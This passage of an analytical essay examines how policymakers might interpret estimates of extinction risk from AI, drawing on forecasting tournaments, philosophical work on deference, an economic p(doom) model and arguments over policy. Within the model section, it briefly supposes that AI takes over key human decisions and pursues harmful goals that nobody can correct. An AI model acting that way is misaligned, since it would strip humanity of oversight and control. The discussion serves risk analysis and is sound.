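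The philosopher Ned Hall separates these two grounds for deference. What he calls a database expert has more information, while an analyst expert is better at judging what the information supports. An official who has read secret reports of false nuclear alarms is a database expert. A superforecaster who knows little about nuclear weapons may still be an analyst expert.

The distinction matters when you know something the expert doesn't. Adam Elga, another philosopher, uses the word "guru" for someone whose judgement you trust even though you have extra information. You shouldn't adopt a guru's credence as it stands. You should adopt the credence she would have if she also knew what you know. If $K$ is your extra information,

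$$P(X \mid K \text{, and the guru's credence in } X \text{ given } K \text{ is } x) = x.$$

The XPT's superforecasters made their forecasts in 2022, when they gave AI only a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the mathematics olympiad by 2025. AI did reach that standard, so a reader who trusts their judgement should want to know what they would say given how fast AI has progressed, rather than simply adopt their 0.38% for extinction from AI. The closest available figure is the 1% they gave on the assumption that AGI arrives by 2070.

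By the end of the XPT, the experts and superforecasters had read one another's arguments and shared much of their information, so a good part of their remaining disagreement came from differences in judgement. A reader cannot defer completely to both groups, because the experts' estimate was 6% and the superforecasters' was 1%.

She might plan to defer to either group if she hears from only one, and to take an average if she hears from both. Surprisingly, that plan is inconsistent. Let $Q$ and $R$ be the two groups' credences, which she doesn't know yet, and let $w$ be the weight she would give to $Q$, somewhere between 0 and 1. Suppose she learns only that $R$ is $r$. She should then adopt $r$. But her credence now must also equal the average of the credences she might have after learning $Q$ as well, so

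$$r = w\,\mathbb{E}[Q \mid R = r] + (1-w)\,r.$$

This means that she must expect $Q$ to equal $r$ on average. By the same reasoning, if she learns only $Q$, she must expect $R$ to equal it on average. Together these imply that $Q^2$, $R^2$ and $QR$ all have the same expected value, and therefore that

$$\mathbb{E}[(Q-R)^2] = 0.$$

Her plan is consistent only if she is certain that the two groups will never disagree. If they might, she has to stop deferring completely to at least one of them and decide how much to trust each. Narayanan and Kapoor would give the superforecasters more weight, because earlier research found that domain experts did worse than people trained in forecasting. That reason looks weaker now that the XPT's experts and superforecasters have been about equally accurate on the questions with known answers.

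### The chance that the argument is wrong

Scientists sometimes calculate that a catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out in *Probing the Improbable* that such a calculation gives the probability of the catastrophe only if the argument behind it is sound. If $X$ is the catastrophe and $A$ means that the argument is sound, the probability people actually need is

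$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A).$$

Suppose the scientists calculate a risk of one in a billion. Their argument looks very solid, so a reader gives it only a one in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw. Even if it is flawed, she thinks the catastrophe is unlikely, again one in 1,000. Then

$$P(X) = 10^{-9} \times 0.999 + 10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} \approx 10^{-6}.$$

The risk is about one in a million, a thousand times what the scientists calculated, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that they made a mistake.

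One in 1,000 may be too low an estimate of the chance that the scientists' argument is flawed. Ord and his colleagues cite an analysis of biomedical papers which estimated that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if they all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many serious flaws never lead to a retraction. An argument can fail because its theory is wrong, its model omits something important, or someone made an arithmetic error. In 1999 NASA lost a spacecraft at Mars because a contractor's software used imperial units where NASA's expected metric ones. Hospital staff get roughly 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though they know that lives depend on getting them right.

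A second argument can reduce the problem if its flaws are independent of the first one's. If each has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are is one in a million. If either argument, when sound, shows that the risk is one in a billion, the total falls from one in a million to about two in a billion. Two arguments that rely on the same theory would help much less.

Doubt about the reasoning behind an estimate raises the estimate if it is very low and lowers it if it is very high, because almost all the alternatives are on that side. If an argument puts the chance of disaster at 99% but has a 10% chance of being flawed, and the risk would then be only 10%, the overall risk is about 90%. The effect on a moderate estimate is usually small. If the reasoning behind an estimate of 3% has a 10% chance of being wrong, and the risk would then be somewhere between 0 and 10%,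 the overall risk is between 2.7% and 3.7%.

People who give a credence in a survey are supposed to have already allowed for their own mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who says that forecasters must include their uncertainty about whether they are wrong, and that this uncertainty often dominates when probabilities are low. They reply that forecasters can only guess at it, since no model can be used to estimate the chance that it is itself wrong. That is true, but the retraction and dosing figures show that the guess can be based on some evidence. Those figures are also a reason to be suspicious of the superforecasters' 0.0001% for extinction from AI by 2030, because a number that low needs an argument with almost no chance of being wrong.

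### Multiplying by eight billion

Suppose a government is considering a measure that would remove a tenth of the risk of extinction from AI. With 8 billion people alive, the expected number of lives it saves is

$$8{,}000{,}000{,}000 \times \tfrac{1}{10} \times p,$$

where $p$ is the risk. If the measure costs $100 billion, the choice of estimate makes an enormous difference to what each expected life costs.

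| Estimate of the risk | Expected lives saved | Cost per expected life |
|---|---|---|
| 3%, the XPT's AI experts | 24 million | $4,200 |
| 0.38%, the XPT's superforecasters | 3 million | $33,000 |
| One in a million | 800 | $125 million |

If the government will pay up to $10 million to prevent one death, the measure is worth its cost whenever the risk is above about one in 80,000. The experts' and the superforecasters' estimates differ by a factor of eight, but both are above that threshold, so officials don't have to choose between them. They still have to decide whether to believe either group over someone who puts the risk at one in a million, which is too low to justify the measure.

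The "tenth" in this calculation is also a guess. A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that officials can't know what a measure achieves unless they know what would happen without it. For asteroids, that is the chance of an impact if nobody tries to deflect the asteroid. AI has no obvious equivalent, because companies make their systems more controllable as part of ordinary product development, and it is hard to say which of that work counts as reducing the risk.

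Höltgen explains why an insurer can safely multiply probabilities by losses. He proves that the policy with the highest expected utility produces the most total utility, provided that the predictions are calibrated on sets of events that matter equally to the person choosing. An insurer has thousands of similar claims, so errors in either direction can cancel out. Human extinction doesn't belong to any set of equally bad events. The total number of extinctions will be either zero or one, and a single forecast of 3% can't match either. Comparing options by expected lives may still be sensible, but it lacks the usual guarantee of producing the best total in the long run.

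### Ranges instead of single numbers

Some philosophers and statisticians think it is a mistake to demand a single number when there is so little evidence. They use imprecise probability, which represents a belief as a range or set of probabilities. Someone who has watched a coin land heads in half of 10,000 tosses might put the probability of heads on the next toss at exactly 50%. For a bent coin that nobody has tossed, a range of 20% to 80% seems to describe her ignorance better than a single number.

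Beard and colleagues describe a method in which an assessor judges how far the evidence supports each outcome separately. In their example, someone might decide that evidence about human adaptability supports a 30% probability that humanity will survive the next 1,000 years and a 10% probability that it won't. The remaining 60% is assigned to neither outcome, so the chance of extinction is between 10% and 70%.

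A range is hard to act on. If an official's range for AI runs from one in a million to 3%, the $100 billion measure is a bargain at the top of the range and a waste of money at the bottom. She could act on the highest figure, but then she may as well have said 3%. Or she could act only when every figure in the range supports the measure, but then the lowest figure is enough to rule it out. If she is free to choose either rule, the range has not helped her to decide.

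Elga gives an example in which this freedom costs money. Suppose someone's credence that AGI will arrive by 2040 is a range from 10% to 80%. One bet loses her $10 if it arrives by then and wins her $15 if it doesn't. A second bet has the opposite payoffs. Each has a negative expected value somewhere in her range, so she may turn both down. But if she accepted both, she would gain $5 whatever happened. A defender can reply that she should consider the two bets together when she knows that both are coming. But officials rarely know which choices they will face next.

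Evidence may not narrow the range much either. If the official learns something ten times as likely in a world heading for disaster as in a safe one, then by Bayes' theorem the bottom of her range rises from one in a million to one in 100,000, and the top from 3% to about 24%. The range still describes what she knows more honestly than its midpoint would, and it shows which decisions depend on the number. But it settles a decision only when the same choice is best at every figure in the range.

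### Quoted guesses in an economic model

The economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner (2026) asked in *The Economics of p(doom)* how much extinction risk society should accept in exchange for faster growth, and how much it should pay to avoid that risk. They divide the path to disaster into four probabilities: that transformative AI arrives ($p_1$), that it takes over the most important decisions from humans ($p_2$), that its goals are then harmful to humanity ($p_3$), and, if they are not, that they become harmful later and nobody can correct them ($p_4$). The total is

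$$p_1 p_2 p_3 + p_1 p_2 (1-p_3)\,p_4.$$

They found no expert estimates of the four parts, so they took well-known people's overall guesses from a campaign website, PauseAI, and made up values for the parts that roughly reproduced each guess. They say clearly that these values are only illustrations and should not be attributed to the people quoted. The table shows the values multiplied together.

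| Person or group | Quoted risk from AI | Chance of a takeover | Chance of disaster after a takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI researcher | 50% | 63% | 76% |
| Elon Musk, head of xAI | 10–20% | 80% | 19% |
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 2% | 19% |
| Yann LeCun, AI researcher | Under 0.01% | 0.5% | 2% |

The calculations of what society should pay begin at the moment of takeover, so they use only the last column. In that column, the superforecasters have the same 19% risk as Musk, and LeCun's risk is about 200 times his quoted figure. Growiec and Prettner calculate that society should be willing to give up 94% of its consumption every year, forever, to remove the 19% risk. With the values based on LeCun's guess, the share is still at least 10%. The 94% applies only after a takeover, which has a 2% chance in the superforecasters' row. Someone told only that their estimate justifies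 spending 94% of consumption could easily miss this condition. The calculation also assumes that the money removes the risk completely.

Growiec and Prettner also did not keep to the definitions behind the estimates. The superforecasters' 0.38% was for extinction, while disaster in the model includes permanent disempowerment. The paper cites Ord's one in six as the probability of human extinction by 2100, although he was estimating existential catastrophe over the next hundred years.

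Growiec and Prettner answer their other question without using quoted guesses. They consider an AI that would raise economic growth to 30% a year but might cause extinction as soon as it took over. With a 3% discount rate and what they consider realistic risk aversion, society should accept this only if the chance of extinction is below 0.28%. The threshold depends heavily on a parameter for how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which they set to 1.5 in their main case. At 2 the acceptable risk is about 0.001%, at 1 it is 45%, and at 0.7 society should accept any risk short of certainty. The eightfold disagreement between the XPT's AI experts and superforecasters is small compared with this variation.

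### Should governments act on the estimates?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor start from the liberal democratic principle that the state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a government restricts the open release of AI models, some companies and users will lose much more than others, and it owes them an explanation of why the risk is high enough to justify the restriction, which a probability alone does not provide.

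A critic can accept this and reply that leaving AI unrestricted may also impose a risk on people who never agreed to it, based on the equally controversial belief that the risk is small. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that those who want restrictions bear the burden of proof. That is a reasonable rule for who has to argue first, but it is not evidence that the risk is low.

They then argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only by pointing to past cases, relying on a well-tested theory, or asking for trust in her own judgement. The past cases people have suggested for AI include the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. None of them shows whether anyone will build a superintelligent machine or lose control of it. The theories don't show this either. Several researchers have estimated how much computation AGI would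 need by assuming that it needs about as much as a human brain, but these estimates have no bearing on whether people could control AGI.

This argument is convincing against a precise figure for the whole catastrophe, but less so against estimates of its parts. Tetlock, whom Narayanan and Kapoor quote, observes that a Greek exit from the eurozone looked unique in 2015 but also belonged to larger classes, such as failed negotiations and forced currency conversions. Similarly, companies have rushed out profitable technologies before, and regulators have failed to stop them. Those cases can inform estimates of some steps toward an AI catastrophe, though not the last ones.

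That leaves the forecaster's judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor call such probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers" and argue that no track record could show who is good at estimating them, partly because ordinary scoring methods hardly penalise people who overestimate rare events. Better-designed tests could detect some of that overestimation, but Narayanan and Kapoor also have a simpler objection that is harder to answer. An excellent record on elections would be no reason to believe a forecaster who announced that aliens would land within a year.

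Their last premise is that even a 1% risk to billions of lives has such a high expected harm that a government which took the figure literally might consider stopping AI development. Some people also count everyone who might ever be born, and then almost any probability makes preventing extinction the top priority. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, in which even a tiny chance that God exists justifies belief because the reward is infinite. But this is an objection to letting expected value decide everything. Officials can limit how far they follow such a calculation and still want to know whether informed people think the risk is 1% or one in a million.

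Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development and adopt policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. One of their readers replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary and likely to increase it. The reader was happy with policies that help when the risk is negligible, but wanted them to help when it is high too.

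A decision still assumes something about the probability when the people making it refuse to state a number. If a government agreed that the $100 billion measure would remove a tenth of the risk but rejected it as not worth the money, it would be acting as if the risk were below one in 80,000. Even Narayanan and Kapoor find a number useful when they discuss Lina Khan's 15%. They say it is about a thousand times higher than anything they would call techno-optimist, which puts their threshold for optimism at around 0.015%.

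Ezra Karger made a similar case when Luisa Rodriguez interviewed him for the podcast episode by Rodriguez and Harris. He thinks decision-makers already rely on unstated forecasts, for example when members of Congress hold a hearing on AI and assume that the risk is large enough to discuss. In his view, published figures give people a common starting point, so that someone can say she is much less worried than the XPT's experts and explain why. He accepts that both groups may be wrong. He also says that there is less evidence so far that subjective forecasts of this kind are useful, and that policymakers find it easier to rely on an analyst who explains the mechanisms than on a "black box number" from people recruited online.

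Karger's defence and Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism are partly compatible, because a figure can be a good way to start an argument without being a good enough reason to restrict what people do. Narayanan and Kapoor don't want forecasters to stop publishing, and they praise the XPT for setting out its reasoning. But they think policymakers should ignore surveys that report only the combined numbers.

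### What a better estimate would cost

Beard and colleagues reviewed the published estimates and found that 45% of their sources relied at least partly on subjective opinion, including every source on AI. They rated each type of method from "very low" to "high" on rigour, handling of uncertainty, usefulness and ease of use. No method scored well on all four. Individual opinions scored high for ease of use but very low for handling uncertainty, and simple surveys of experts did only a little better.

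Using a model instead of opinion doesn't guarantee agreement. Two groups of researchers used the same simple model to estimate the risk of a pandemic from experiments that make flu viruses more dangerous. Their results differed by a factor of more than 10 million, a wider gap than that between 3% and one in a million.

Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) replied to the review. His GCRI summary, *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, says that the methods with the best results were generally the hardest to use, so he asks whether the work is always necessary. He argues that a number matters only if it affects a decision, and that an action that reduces a risk without any downside is worth taking whatever the size of the risk. He adds that decision-makers often care less about the figure than about what they can learn from the analysis. In *Existential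 Risk Assessment*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) accepted that there is a trade-off between rigour and ease, but thought researchers could easily improve on both.

One easy improvement is to state confidence separately from probability. Beard and colleagues recommend following the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which uses words such as "likely" for how probable something is and a separate scale for how good the evidence is and how far experts agree. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Jeffrey Friedman and the economist Richard Zeckhauser, who explain why two forecasts with the same probability can call for different decisions. Officials also need to know how sound the evidence is, how widely reasonable people differ, and how much the estimate is likely to change as new information comes in. Narayanan and Kapoor think estimates of AI risk do badly on the first two.

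Suppose one official hears that a dam has a 1% chance of failing, based on the records of hundreds of similar dams. Another hears that AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction, based on a panel whose answers range from one in a million to 50%. The first official can decide now, while the second might prefer to pay for more research, but only if it is likely to change people's minds in time. The Forecasting Research Institute's study of people who disagreed sharply about AI suggests that waiting may not help her much, since even learning the answer to the best question the study found was expected to narrow their disagreement very little by 2030.

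### Uses that need less precision

Ranking risks requires less accuracy than measuring them. In the XPT, AI experts' and superforecasters' estimates of the risk of extinction from AI differed by a factor of eight, but the tournament's experts and superforecasters both put AI well above nuclear war and nuclear war well above asteroids. If everyone overstates every risk by the same factor, the order stays the same, but it could be wrong if people exaggerate some risks more than others, for example because they have seen more films about them. The largest risk is also not necessarily the best one to spend money on, since a smaller one may be much cheaper to reduce.

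The numbers can also help people find out what they disagree about. In the same study of AI disagreements, the worried group said their estimates would depend heavily on whether at least two major powers fought a declared war lasting a year or more by 2030. Karger suggests that they expected such a war to speed up investment in AI. Sceptics can dispute that reasoning without accepting anybody's percentage, and an official who hears it learns of a possible link between war and AI risk that she could not have learned from the 25% alone.

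Tracking changes over time requires consistency more than accuracy. Even if people overstate a risk tenfold, something has probably changed when they double their estimates. The comparison works best when the same people answer the same question each time. Karger's model for this is the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which has asked economists about inflation, growth and unemployment since the 1960s. Statisticians publish the actual inflation figure every month, so inflation forecasts can be checked in a way that extinction forecasts never will be.

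For many decisions, officials can also calculate the lowest risk that would justify a measure's cost. Better surveillance of new diseases may be worth paying for because of ordinary outbreaks alone, so officials need not agree on the chance of an engineered plague that kills everyone. For the $100 billion AI measure, an error of a factor of ten in either XPT group's median would not change the answer. But suppose a ban on releasing powerful AI models openly would be worth its cost only if the risk of extinction were above 1%. The ban would be justified if the experts' 3% were right but not if the superforecasters' 0.38% were, so officials would have to decide by examining the reasons behind the two figures.
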